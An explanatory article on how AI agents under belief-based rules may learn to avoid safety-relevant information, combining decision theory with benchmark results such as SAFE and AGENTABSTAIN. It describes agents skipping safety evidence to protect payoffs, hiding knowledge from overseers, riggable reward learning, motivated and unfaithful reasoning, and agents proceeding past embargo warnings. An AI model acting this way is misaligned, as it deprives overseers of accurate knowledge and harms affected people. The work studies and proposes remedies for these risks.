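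The studies measured cheating, not blame, so they don't show whether other people accept the excuse. On Spiekermann and Weiss's subjective reading, a person who asks the machine for profit might claim that she never believed it would lie. She could avoid that belief only by not thinking about it, because the only way to earn more in a game of reporting die rolls is to lie.

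## How an AI agent under constraints could learn to avoid information

Most explanations of strategic ignorance rely on guilt, self-image or fear of blame. An AI agent could learn the same behaviour without any of these if a rule limits its actions according to what it believes and training rewards it for its results.

Suppose an AI agent plays the dictator in the original experiment, and its designers reward it with whatever the dictator earns. They also impose a belief-threshold constraint, which forbids any action that the agent believes is more than 60% likely to harm the recipient. Harm means leaving the recipient with $1 when the other option would have paid $5. A filter that can read the agent's beliefs enforces the rule, so the agent cannot break it.

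If the agent doesn't look, it puts the probability that A does harm at 50%. The rule allows A, so the agent takes it and earns $6. If the agent looks, it finds the conflict state half the time, has to take B and earns $5. The other half of the time it finds the aligned state, takes A and earns $6. Looking therefore earns $5.50 on average, so the value of looking is −$0.50.

An agent that looks with probability q earns 6 − 0.5q dollars on average. A learner that compares average rewards will drift towards not looking, because every reduction in q raises its reward. It doesn't need to plan this or have any notion of an excuse. Once it stops looking entirely, the agent earns 50 cents more per round than if it always looked, and the recipient averages $3 instead of $5.

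The agent has a reason to avoid information only because the filter strictly blocks actions it knows are harmful. If it could ignore the rule, it would take A whatever it found, so it would lose nothing by looking.

The same thing could happen in ordinary business. A company might forbid its purchasing agent to order from any supplier that the agent thinks is more than 60% likely to use forced labour. If the agent puts the likelihood at 50% for the cheapest supplier, it can already order from that supplier. Reading the supplier's audit report could raise the estimate above 60% and lose the agent its best price, with no possible gain for the agent.

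### Why a threshold makes information costly

The theorem that free information cannot hurt requires the agent's best available payoff to be a convex function of its beliefs, and the threshold makes that function non-convex. Let p be the probability of the conflict state. The agent's best permitted payoff is 6 when p is at most 0.6 and 5 when p is higher, so the graph is flat except for a step down at 0.6.

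Looking moves p to either 0 or 1, so the average payoff from looking is 6 − p, which is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. At p = 0.5 the average is 5.5, below the step function's value of 6.

| Probability of conflict before looking | Payoff without looking | Average payoff from looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.00 | 5.90 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 5.50 | −0.50 |
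| 60% | 6.00 | 5.40 | −0.60 |
| 61% | 5.00 | 5.39 | +0.39 |
| 90% | 5.00 | 5.10 | +0.10 |

The agent has the most to lose from looking when it is just inside the limit. Just outside the limit, it would pay up to 39 cents to look, because the information might allow it to take A. Spiekermann and Weiss's shopper, who avoids films about caged hens but reads about organic food scams, has the same incentives.

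An agent that can gather evidence a little at a time can do even better. Suppose it starts with a 70% estimate that it is in the conflict state and stops as soon as that estimate falls to 60%. It will reach 60% in 75% of rounds, and in the rest it will become certain that it is in the conflict state. Its average payoff is $5.75, compared with $5.30 for finding out the truth. It never breaks the rule, and its evidence supports every belief it holds, yet it harms the recipient in 45% of rounds. An agent that already has all the data could do the same by stopping a long calculation when the running estimate is convenient.

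If a penalty proportional to expected harm replaces the rule, an action reduces the agent's payoff by F times the probability that it does harm. Option A is then worth 6 − Fp and option B is worth 5 − F(1 − p). Both payoffs are linear in p, so the higher of the two is again convex in p and information cannot have negative value.

The two constraints differ in what the agent gains by learning that A is harmless. Under the charge, it saves money, which offsets what it loses by learning that A is harmful. Under the threshold, an agent at 50% gains nothing, because it could take A anyway, but it loses a dollar if it learns that A is harmful. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) proves the general result that a change to a decision problem makes information more valuable if and only if it makes the payoff more convex as a function of belief.

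Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, explain why writing the rule into the payoffs, as a huge loss for breaking it, doesn't rescue the theorem. The theorem holds for any payoff table, and a ban on A in the conflict state would fit into the table as an enormous loss in one cell. But the threshold rule allows A in the conflict state as long as the agent doesn't know it is in that state. The same action in the same state is sometimes permitted and sometimes not, so no single number in that cell can represent the rule.

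### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers found this problem about 50 years ago in chance-constrained programming, a method for finding the best plan that meets a requirement with at least a set probability. A warehouse manager might look for the cheapest stock level that gives a 95% chance of meeting demand. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which information had negative value, and perfect information was worth even less than information from a sample.

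The dictator game can reproduce this ordering. Suppose a hint has a 20% chance of raising the agent's estimated probability of the conflict state from 50% to 90%, and otherwise lowers it to 40%. The hint costs the agent a dollar one time in five, so it is worth −$0.20, while the full truth is worth −$0.50.

Blau called the result an apparent dilemma and drew wider conclusions about Bayesian decision theory. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, objected that he had only hinted at these conclusions. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, analysed the value of a sample in such problems, using a utility function under which the value of information behaved normally. LaValle (1987), in a *Response*, pointed out that the utility-function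 version was not equivalent to the original constrained problem, so it didn't refute Blau's example. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used a numerical example to show how hard it is to interpret the value of information in chance-constrained programming.

Some critics blamed the method, and *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* calls it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". That may well be right if the aim is to describe a sensible decision-maker's preferences. But regulators and AI developers can impose a probability limit on an agent whether or not it reflects anyone's preferences, and the agent will then face Blau's incentives.

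### Inspections that owners would pay to avoid

Pozzi and his co-authors study this situation in civil engineering. A manager must repair a structure if its probability of failure exceeds a limit set by society. She bears only part of the cost of a failure, so she would tolerate a higher risk than society does.

Suppose that repairing a bridge costs 10, and that a collapse would cost its owner 20 and society as a whole 50. The owner would choose to repair the bridge only if the risk of collapse were above 50%, but the law requires repair above 20%. The risk is currently estimated at 18%. A rough inspection would change that estimate to either 6% or 30%, with equal probability.

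| | Owner's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Rough inspection | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Perfect inspection | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The rough inspection saves society 2.5 but costs the owner 2, so he would pay up to a fifth of the price of a repair to prevent it. He would welcome a perfect inspection, however, because he doesn't want to leave a bridge standing if it is certain to collapse. The AI dictator shares no such interest with the recipient. It would prefer A even in a known conflict state, so perfect information would also make it worse off.

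In Pozzi and colleagues' example, the manager would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to avoid an inspection. If she is right at the limit, she would pay 35% to avoid an inspection that reveals almost nothing, because even a tiny change in her estimate can force a repair. A manager just above the limit would pay as much to have the same inspection, hoping to escape the repair. Pozzi and colleagues also cite a report that an environmental clean-up project took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

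Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, extend the analysis to repeated decisions and find that the manager can avoid information whether it is available once or at every step. They assume that she shares everything she learns with the regulator. This assumption matters for AI agents too, because an agent whose overseers can't see what it has learned could get the information, hide it and take A. Better monitoring of the agent's beliefs would stop it from hiding what it knows but give it more reason to avoid learning.

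### From incentive to behaviour

A difference of 50 cents doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to skip. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive that is present, one that is revealed to a learner and one that the learner pursues. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

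In the dictator game, the agent has an incentive not to look at the payoffs as soon as designers reward its earnings and enforce the threshold. But it won't discover this incentive if training never connects the decision to look with the money that follows. Designers could show the payoffs automatically throughout training, so that the agent never chooses whether to look, or they could train that decision separately by having the agent imitate people who always look. A learner that judges each step only by its immediate reward would also miss the incentive, because clicking and not clicking both earn nothing at that moment.

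An agent trained on the total reward from each round can detect the incentive, provided it tries both looking and skipping. Whether it then acts on the incentive depends partly on how much experience it gets. A few dozen rounds would be plenty in the bare game, but in a long task, other influences on the reward may hide the difference. If they make the reward vary with a standard deviation of $10, the agent needs about 3,200 rounds each of looking and skipping before a gap of 50 cents reaches two standard errors. A capable language model might not need the practice, since it could read the rule and work out the incentive.

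Krueger and his co-authors also show how easily a hidden incentive can be revealed. In one test, a learner plays a repeated game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The learners were designed to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should have defected, and the ordinary ones almost always did.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher and spread, and many populations ended up cooperating. Q-learning, a different method, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three out of five runs without this selection, because it failed to separate the effect of its current move from that of its previous one.

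Designers could also end up with an agent that rarely looks, even if they kept it from learning to skip. Suppose they train several versions, some of which happen to look more often than others, and release the one with the highest score. A version that looks 90% of the time averages $5.55, while one that looks 10% of the time averages $5.95. The designers would pick the second even if no version had learned anything about the value of looking.

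As a safeguard, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's cooperation went to another learner. This worked well in simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in a simulation of a news recommender. Hiding an incentive is therefore unreliable, and removing it is safer where possible. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, found that current models skipped safety evidence mainly because of retrieval costs and threats to their payoff, rather than to avoid the duties that knowing would create.

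### Charging for harm

One way to remove the incentive to avoid information is to charge the agent a penalty F whenever its choice harms the recipient, whether or not it knew. If the threshold rule stays in force, an agent that looks never does harm and averages $5.50. An agent that skips looking and takes A does harm half the time and averages $6 − F/2. Looking therefore earns (F − 1)/2 more on average than skipping, so the agent does better by looking once F exceeds $1.

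The threshold rule is then unnecessary in this game, because an agent facing a penalty above $1 would choose B anyway when it knows it is in the conflict state. Pozzi and colleagues recommend this kind of solution for infrastructure. If penalties and subsidies make the manager's costs proportional to society's, she will want the same repairs and inspections as society.

The penalty has to cover harm the agent causes unknowingly. If it covered only knowing harm, the agent could avoid it by not looking, which would recreate the original problem even without the threshold. Such a penalty would play the same role as guilt in the formula for the guilt-prone dictator.

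The main difficulty is that somebody has to find out about the harm. If overseers detect only one case in ten, the penalty must exceed $10 to have the same effect. Some harms appear years later or never come to light, and an agent might learn to cause the kinds that nobody checks for. The agent's designers could instead charge it before any harm occurs, in proportion to the probability of harm, an option that Pozzi and his co-authors also discuss. But this requires an accurate reading of the agent's beliefs and rewards the agent for making harm look less likely.

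A penalty also allows a harmful choice that the threshold rule would block, if the choice earns enough. With F set at $2, an agent that could earn $9 from A would look, see that A harms the recipient, and take it anyway, because the $7 left after the penalty is still more than $5.

### Applying the limit to the whole plan

Designers could keep the 60% limit but apply it to the agent's whole plan before the game begins. The plan "look, then take A whatever happens" harms the recipient half the time, so it is within the limit and earns $6. Looking no longer reduces the agent's earnings, because the agent can always plan to ignore what it sees.

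But this removes the agent's loss only by letting it knowingly do harm. The recipient still gets $3 on average, and the agent has no reason to look unless looking helps it in some other way.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would do 10 units of damage to the wheels. The rover's expected damage, as calculated before it sets out, must be 5 or less. On the way, a sensor reading raises the probability of rocks to 80%, and so the expected damage to 8. The best plan under the limit is still to enter Tunnel A, because a reassuring reading was just as likely and the average over both possible readings is 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

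Ho and colleagues make the rover respect the limit at every later point, given what it has learned by then. This prevents the knowing damage that a limit on the whole plan permits, but it again gives the rover a reason to avoid information. In their simplified version of the cave, the rover can either commit to tunnel B at once or continue and get the sensor reading first. If it knows it will have to obey the limit after the reading, it earns more by committing at once. This is the same problem the dictator faces, though Ho and colleagues present it as an inconsistency between planning and replanning.

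### Making the agent look

The most direct remedy is to require the agent to reveal the payoffs before it chooses. The agent then averages $5.50, and the recipient gets $5 every time. Designers could also pay the agent a bonus of more than 50 cents for looking.

In the dictator game, looking is worth $1.50 to the two players together. When looking isn't free, a blanket requirement to look would also impose checks that cost more than that, or that couldn't change any decision, and a blanket bonus for looking would pay for them. Pozzi and his co-authors mention a more selective rule, in which the law sets a formula for the value of information to society and requires an inspection whenever that value exceeds the inspection's cost. They expect this rule to be controversial.

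Requiring the agent to inspect also works badly if it can choose how to do so. A test that moved its estimate from 50% to either 40% or 60% would satisfy the requirement and leave A permitted in both cases. An agent rewarded for results would learn to prefer such tests. Requiring the agent to think is even harder, since designers can demand a certain number of steps but can't easily tell whether the agent used them to consider the question.

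| Arrangement | Earnings without looking | Earnings from looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule alone | $6.00 | $5.50 | −$0.50 |
| Threshold rule and a $1 penalty for harm | $5.50 | $5.50 | $0 |
| Threshold rule and a $2 penalty for harm | $5.00 | $5.50 | $0.50 |
| Limit on the whole plan | $6.00 | $6.00 | $0 |
| Threshold rule and a 75-cent bonus for looking | $6.00 | $6.25 | $0.25 |
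| Threshold rule and compulsory looking | Not permitted | $5.50 | No choice to make |

Compulsory inspection seems the best of these when a check takes little effort and has a clear answer, such as the dictator's click. It doesn't require estimating how often overseers will detect harm. A penalty for actual harm is more promising for open-ended investigations, where nobody can specify a proper check in advance, because it gives the agent a reason to choose a good test.

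### Agents that choose what to learn about their goals

The examples so far assume a fixed reward and an agent that is uncertain only about the world. Some AI systems also have to learn what they should be rewarded for, usually by asking people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent may refuse to ask if it is already pursuing reward while it learns.

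In one simulation, a robot on a small grid has to find out whether it should go into banking or medicine. Reaching a pile of money earns 10 points if the right answer is banking, and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 point if it is medicine. Each move loses the robot 0.1 points. It can ask either parent, and the first answer it gets determines which career is right. Until it asks, its reward is an equal mixture of the banking and medicine rewards.

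In one version, both parents would say medicine, and the robot's model of the world already includes this. If it asked, it would score at most 0.7 points. By not asking, it keeps the mixed reward, goes straight for the money and gives itself 4.9 points. By the standard its parents would have given it, the same behavior scores −0.1.

The theorem about free information fails here for a different reason than in the dictator game. The robot counts medicine as 50% likely to be its goal if it doesn't ask and 100% likely if it does. Asking therefore shifts the odds predictably, which ordinary evidence cannot do. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the expected result of the process in this way.

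The same flaw can make an agent ask unnecessary questions. Suppose the robot already knows that the mother would say banking and the father would say medicine. It still walks to the mother to ask, then walks back to the money. It scores 9.5, but could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money.

They propose defining the goal as whatever the mother would have said if the robot had gone straight to her. The robot can't change that answer by staying away, so in the first version it goes directly to the stethoscope. The drawback is that designers must specify the whole learning process in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and his co-authors expect that almost any process people can modify while the agent is running will be riggable. This is a serious limitation, because being able to correct a running system is one of the main reasons to have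 it learn from people.

### Consulting a human who knows less

An agent may also decline to consult a person even when both want the same thing. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that can act on its own, shut itself down or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. In an earlier version of the game, the human knew everything the AI knew, and the AI could always do best by waiting. In the new version, each may know something the other doesn't.

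In one example, the human's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the AI has code that suits only one of them. The human knows which system the computer runs, and the AI knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and both get 0 if the code isn't run.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human does best by approving only on the new system, and the two average 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, they average 1.75.

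The AI isn't avoiding information here. If the human could tell it which system she had, it would run the code only when the code matched her system, and they would average 2. Waiting is worse because it leaves the decision to someone who can't see the code. An overseer who saw only that the AI hadn't asked might mistake this for strategic ignorance.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human or the AI better information never lowers their shared payoff if both play optimally. The theorem therefore holds again when the two share a goal and coordinate well. It can fail if the human ignores what the AI's decision to wait reveals. Giving her better information can then lead to worse results, and the AI could have an incentive to keep her less informed. Even when both play optimally, better information can make the AI wait less often, so informing overseers won't necessarily make an AI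 more willing to defer to them.

### Ignorance by design

*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes using an aversion to information as a safety measure. Its "oblivious agent" has a hidden goal that it can use to score possible outcomes but can't examine. The agent's total utility is the hidden score minus a penalty for how much it knows about the goal. It forgets each score after acting and can't delete anything else from its memory.

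Such an agent will avoid working out its own goal, because knowing it would permanently lower the agent's utility. Garcia argues that this makes the agent behave well. If it does something its designers dislike, they will correct it, and it will learn about the goal from the correction. The agent therefore tries to predict what they would approve of and does that, whatever the hidden goal is.

The proposal is conceptual. Garcia thinks a proper experiment isn't yet possible, because it would need an agent that understands people's intentions well enough. The argument also depends on designers noticing bad behaviour. An oblivious agent loses utility when it is corrected, not when it does something wrong, so it would do as well by hiding bad behaviour as by avoiding it. Garcia replies that a large enough penalty makes deception not worth the risk unless the agent is certain of success, but concedes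 that the agent might try to change what its designers want. Even if the penalty deters deception, the agent would still have a reason to avoid evidence of its own mistakes, which its designers would need it to look for.

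## Tests of whether language models look before acting

An agent that would gain by avoiding information may still never learn to avoid it, so experiments are needed to find out whether language models do. The most direct experiment so far is SAFE (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation), a benchmark that Tafveez released in September 2026. It measures how often language models check for safety problems before acting when the check is optional.

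### The SAFE benchmark

In each scenario, a model plays a professional who is about to launch an AI system, such as a hospital triage assistant or a fraud detector. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns nothing. The points exist only in the prompt, so the model has nothing real to gain or lose.

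The evidence has a stated 10%, 40% or 70% chance of showing a problem. Problems have four levels of severity, from a documentation error that affects nobody to a bias that raises error rates by 34% for a protected group. Looking either deducts 0, 10, 30 or 60 points or triggers a mandatory review that might cancel the project. The evidence may be a report on offer, a report that might be somewhere in the files, or a mass of old project records. Combining these with five fields of work gives 900 scenarios.

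OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each faced every scenario five times. The table gives the share of runs in which they looked at the report when one was offered.

| Model | All runs | From lowest to highest severity | From 10% to 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
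| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Severity strongly affected how often models looked, while the stated probability changed the rates by at most 21 percentage points. Models also looked less often when they had to give up more points, although Opus hardly changed.

Models that looked at the evidence usually acted on it. In runs where the model chose to look and the problem was serious enough to require a halt, o3 halted the launch 88% of the time, GPT-5.5 94% and both Claude models 100%. SAFE has no full-information baseline, so nobody knows what the models would have done in the other runs if they had seen the evidence.

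The rates may also be higher than they would be in ordinary work, because in SAFE the model is asked outright whether it wants the evidence. People often look more when they are asked outright in the dictator game. Tafveez acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't test whether models would notice missing information by themselves.

### What a payoff-maximiser would do

Tafveez doesn't calculate how often a model that cared only about points should look, but the payoffs make it easy to work out. Suppose that an undetected problem always makes the launch fail. If the chance of a problem is p, launching without looking earns 100 − 250p on average. Looking at a cost of c, and halting if there is a problem, earns 100 − 100p − c. The value of looking is the difference:

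150p − c.

| Chance of a problem | Free | 10 points | 30 points | 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −15 | −45 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 105 | 95 | 75 | 45 |

A payoff-maximiser would skip the evidence only when a problem was unlikely and looking reduced the payoff by 30 points or more. It would be indifferent if the chance of a problem was 40% and looking reduced the payoff by 60 points. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% would raise its inspection rate from 50% to 100%. The rates of the three models with room to rise increased by only 13 to 21 percentage points. The models' rates also include scenarios with a mandatory review, but even if a payoff-maximiser's choice in those scenarios never changed, its overall rate would rise by 40 percentage points.

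On the other hand, severity should make no difference under this assumption, since every problem has the same result. The models seem to have assumed, sensibly, that a documentation error was unlikely to make a launch fail. If f is the chance that an undetected problem causes failure, the value of looking becomes

p × max(0, 250f − 100) − c.

When f is below 40%, looking gains the model no points, even if it carries no penalty, because the model would do best to launch anyway. So o3, which looked in only 15% of the least severe cases, was closer to maximising its points there than Opus, which looked in 85%.

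A payoff-maximiser might treat the two higher levels of severity as certain to cause failure and the two lower ones as mostly harmless. In the scenarios where looking lost points, it would then look between 38% and 54% of the time, depending on what it did when both options had the same expected payoff. o3 looked 48% of the time, so its low rate isn't in itself a sign of avoidance. Still, its weak response to probability shows that it wasn't maximising its points very precisely. The points also leave out most of the harm to users, who would presumably prefer a model that looks more often than the points justify.

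### Cost, duty and the threat of cancellation

Tafveez tested models for strategic ignorance in 50 scenarios, separately varying the cost of looking at a report and the duty created by finding a problem. Looking was either free or cost 60 points. Finding a problem created no duty, a duty to fix it before launch, or the same duty with a warning that this might delay or cancel the project. The two were varied separately because a model that skips a 60-point report may think it too expensive rather than be avoiding the duty.

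When looking was free and created no duty, all four models looked every time. Charging 60 points reduced the rate to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

The duty had a much smaller effect. When looking was free, the duty alone reduced inspection to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet. Adding the warning about cancellation reduced it to 40% for o3 and 90% for Sonnet. GPT-5.5 and Opus still looked every time.

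According to Tafveez, the greater effect of the threat to the payoff weakens the case for strategic ignorance, but o3's behaviour still looks much like it. There is little reason to avoid a duty that requires no sacrifice, and the warning applied only if the model found a problem. A model that skips the check because of the warning is declining free information because it could stop the launch, much as a dictator may decline it because knowing could cost her a dollar.

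Whether o3 gained by skipping depends on how likely it thought a problem was to cause failure. If finding a problem always forces the model to cancel, free information is worth

p(250f − 100).

The maximum no longer applies because the model can no longer choose to launch anyway. With p at 40% and f at 20%, looking loses 20 points on average. If f is above 40%, looking gains points on average despite the warning, and skipping is just a mistake. Breaking the results down by severity would help show how much of o3's avoidance made sense.

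Other results are evidence against a general tendency to avoid inconvenient knowledge. When looking carried a 60-point penalty, adding the duty and the warning raised the rate of looking from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus. In the main benchmark, the mandatory review that might cancel the project also raised inspection to nearly 100% for every model except o3, which looked more often but did not come close to 100%. Tafveez suggests that such wording makes looking seem like part of the normal procedure.

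Tafveez also took cases in which models had skipped looking despite a duty, and removed the duty. o3 then looked in 64% of its 25 cases, Sonnet in 8% of its 25 and GPT-5.5 in none of its 23. Opus had never skipped looking under these conditions, so it had no cases to test.

Strategic ignorance is therefore a plausible explanation for one of the four models, o3, which is also the oldest. The 50 scenarios included many in which models had previously tended to skip looking, so the rates don't show how common the behaviour is. Newer models have since replaced all four, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on them.

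### Why the models' own explanations settle little

Each model also had to explain its choice in three to five sentences, and Tafveez used another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to sort the explanations. Gemini put none of the explanations for skipping under strategic ignorance and at least 99% under expected value, the category for arguments that looking wasn't worth the cost.

The coding rule makes this result less informative than it seems. An explanation counted as strategic ignorance only if it presented not knowing as useful in itself. Tafveez's example is someone who would rather not know because finding a problem would make them responsible for a delay. A model with the same motive could write that the review was too expensive for such an unlikely problem, and Gemini would classify this as expected-value reasoning. Every prompt also included payoffs and a probability, which encourage explanations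 in those terms.

Two people checked 90 of the labels and agreed with Gemini 92% to 94% of the time. But Tafveez chose the sample from the labels Gemini had assigned, so it included no explanation for skipping that Gemini had labelled strategic ignorance. The check therefore gives little evidence of how well Gemini would identify strategic ignorance.

Even so, the absence of such explanations is somewhat surprising, since several of the Frankfurt dictators openly gave them. Either there were different reasons behind the models' choices, or the models' explanations were less candid.

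Two results give good reason to doubt that models' explanations reveal what influenced their decisions. When Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem in cases where Sonnet had skipped, Sonnet's new explanation mentioned the increase more than 90% of the time, but its decision changed in only 30% of cases. When Tafveez replaced a mass of old records with a possible report, between 48% and 80% of decisions changed, depending on the model, but the explanations often didn't mention the report.

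Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied such omissions by examining models' internals. They gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that an expert favoured a particular answer. The models often switched to the suggested answer and then justified it without mentioning the hint.

For these cases, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a classifier to predict whether the hint would change the answer, using the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that had read the full reasoning. Once the reasoning was complete, the classifier did better.

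A stronger reader than GPT-5 nano might have narrowed the gap. The models were also using information they already had, not declining to get it. But if a model can follow a hint and justify its answer on other grounds, it could also skip an inconvenient report and give the cost as its reason. So the lack of openly strategic explanations in SAFE is only weak evidence that the models had no strategic motive.

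### Training that bends a model's reasoning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, can also distort how the model reasons about a rule. Howe and Carroll showed this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

In one of their five setups, they rewarded the model for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger, later one. They then gave it written principles that favoured the later payoff and had it reason through them before answering. In another setup, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests and then gave it principles about avoiding harm.

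Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and their reasoning became more strained. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people, raise awareness and so help to combat racism. Howe and Carroll had rewarded only the final answers and the correct format, so they hadn't rewarded such arguments directly.

They call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion fixed in advance, and distinguish it from an unfaithful explanation. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models gave unfaithful explanations, because their written reasoning left out the hint that had changed the answer. A model can also accurately report reasoning that was biased from the start, so more honest reporting wouldn't necessarily remove the bias.

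To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and came within a point of Gemini's score on 46. The measurement therefore seems reasonably sound, but the evidence comes from one small model and a single run of each experiment.

The main prompt may also have encouraged rationalisation. In every setup except the one with harmful requests, it told the model to state the answer it thought correct before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll instead told the models to follow the principles directly, compliance was generally higher but still fell during training in most setups.

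This behaviour is closer to Konow's letter-stuffing experiment than to the hidden-information game. The model had all the facts and the rule, and its interpretation of the rule changed. It also had no need to stay ignorant, because nothing prevented it from breaking the rule. Still, if rewarding answers can change how a model reasons about a rule, rewarding results might also change which facts it looks up, though Howe and Carroll didn't test this.

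### Information that agents see and don't use

AI agents also miss useful information when they have no reason to avoid it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete task solutions where agents were likely to come across them. Some were files in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as managing email, the help page listed a command that returned the complete solution.

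| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw that a solution existed | Runs in which it used or opened the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79% to 81% | 37% to 50% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 53% to 98% | 6% to 17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

Using the solution would have raised the agents' scores, so a wish to protect a payoff can't explain why they ignored it. They resemble the participants in Exley and Kessler's experiments who didn't click to reveal hidden payoffs even when those payoffs were their own. Some agents may have treated using the solution as cheating, in which case ignoring it was good behaviour. But inattention probably explains much of the result, because telling agents to explore before acting also improved their scores on the original benchmarks, which contained no planted solutions.

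More reasoning also helped. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs with a low reasoning setting and 37% with a high one. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that these agents start editing by habit before examining their surroundings.

On the AppWorld benchmark, a model trained on the benchmark's own tasks saw the solution more often than one trained on a broader set of command-line tasks (98% of runs compared with 91%), but used it less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). Narrow training can therefore make an agent overlook things without giving it an incentive to avoid them. An experiment that finds agents ignoring safety evidence after training would have to rule out this explanation.

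Agents also proceed after coming across information that should stop them. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consisted of a task that was safe to carry out and a version with a single change that meant the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, an agent might be asked to summarise the approved 2024 draft of a policy, then find that the official register lists the approved version as 2025.

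On average, models correctly carried out 81% of the safe tasks but held back on only 59% of those where they should have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

In some tasks, the warning appeared only after the agent had started work. For these, Liu and colleagues checked whether the warning had appeared before the agent went ahead. The table gives the results for all 17 models together and for four of them.

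| Model | Held back correctly | Saw the warning and proceeded | Never came across the warning | Acted before it could see the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 62.6% | 27.6% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 17.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 28.1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 22.1% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.3% | 36.1% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

In 74% of the failures, the warning had appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. Liu and colleagues count this as having seen the warning and conclude that the main problem is compliance, not awareness. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent may overlook text in its tool output. Engländer and colleagues' agents were also shown the solution and mostly carried on as if it weren't there. The embargoed document is a clear case of an agent noticing a restriction and proceeding anyway,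 but many of the other failures could be due to inattention.

Only runs in which the agent never came across the warning could involve strategic ignorance, and even these may just reflect a poor search. Such runs were rare for the GPT-5 models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Those models failed mostly because of what they did with information they already had.

### An experiment closer to the human one

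None of these studies reproduces the hidden-information experiment, but *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* (Hua, 2026) describes a plan to run it on a language model. The plan includes a full-information baseline, a hidden-information treatment and a placebo in which all the payoffs go to the decision-maker. The placebo resembles the version of the game that Exley and Kessler used to check for inattention.

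Hua will count the results as evidence of moral wiggle room only if the model both looks less often when its choice can hurt someone else than in the placebo, and chooses selfishly more often when the payoffs are hidden than when they are visible. Hua predicts neither pattern, reasoning that a language model has no self-image to protect.

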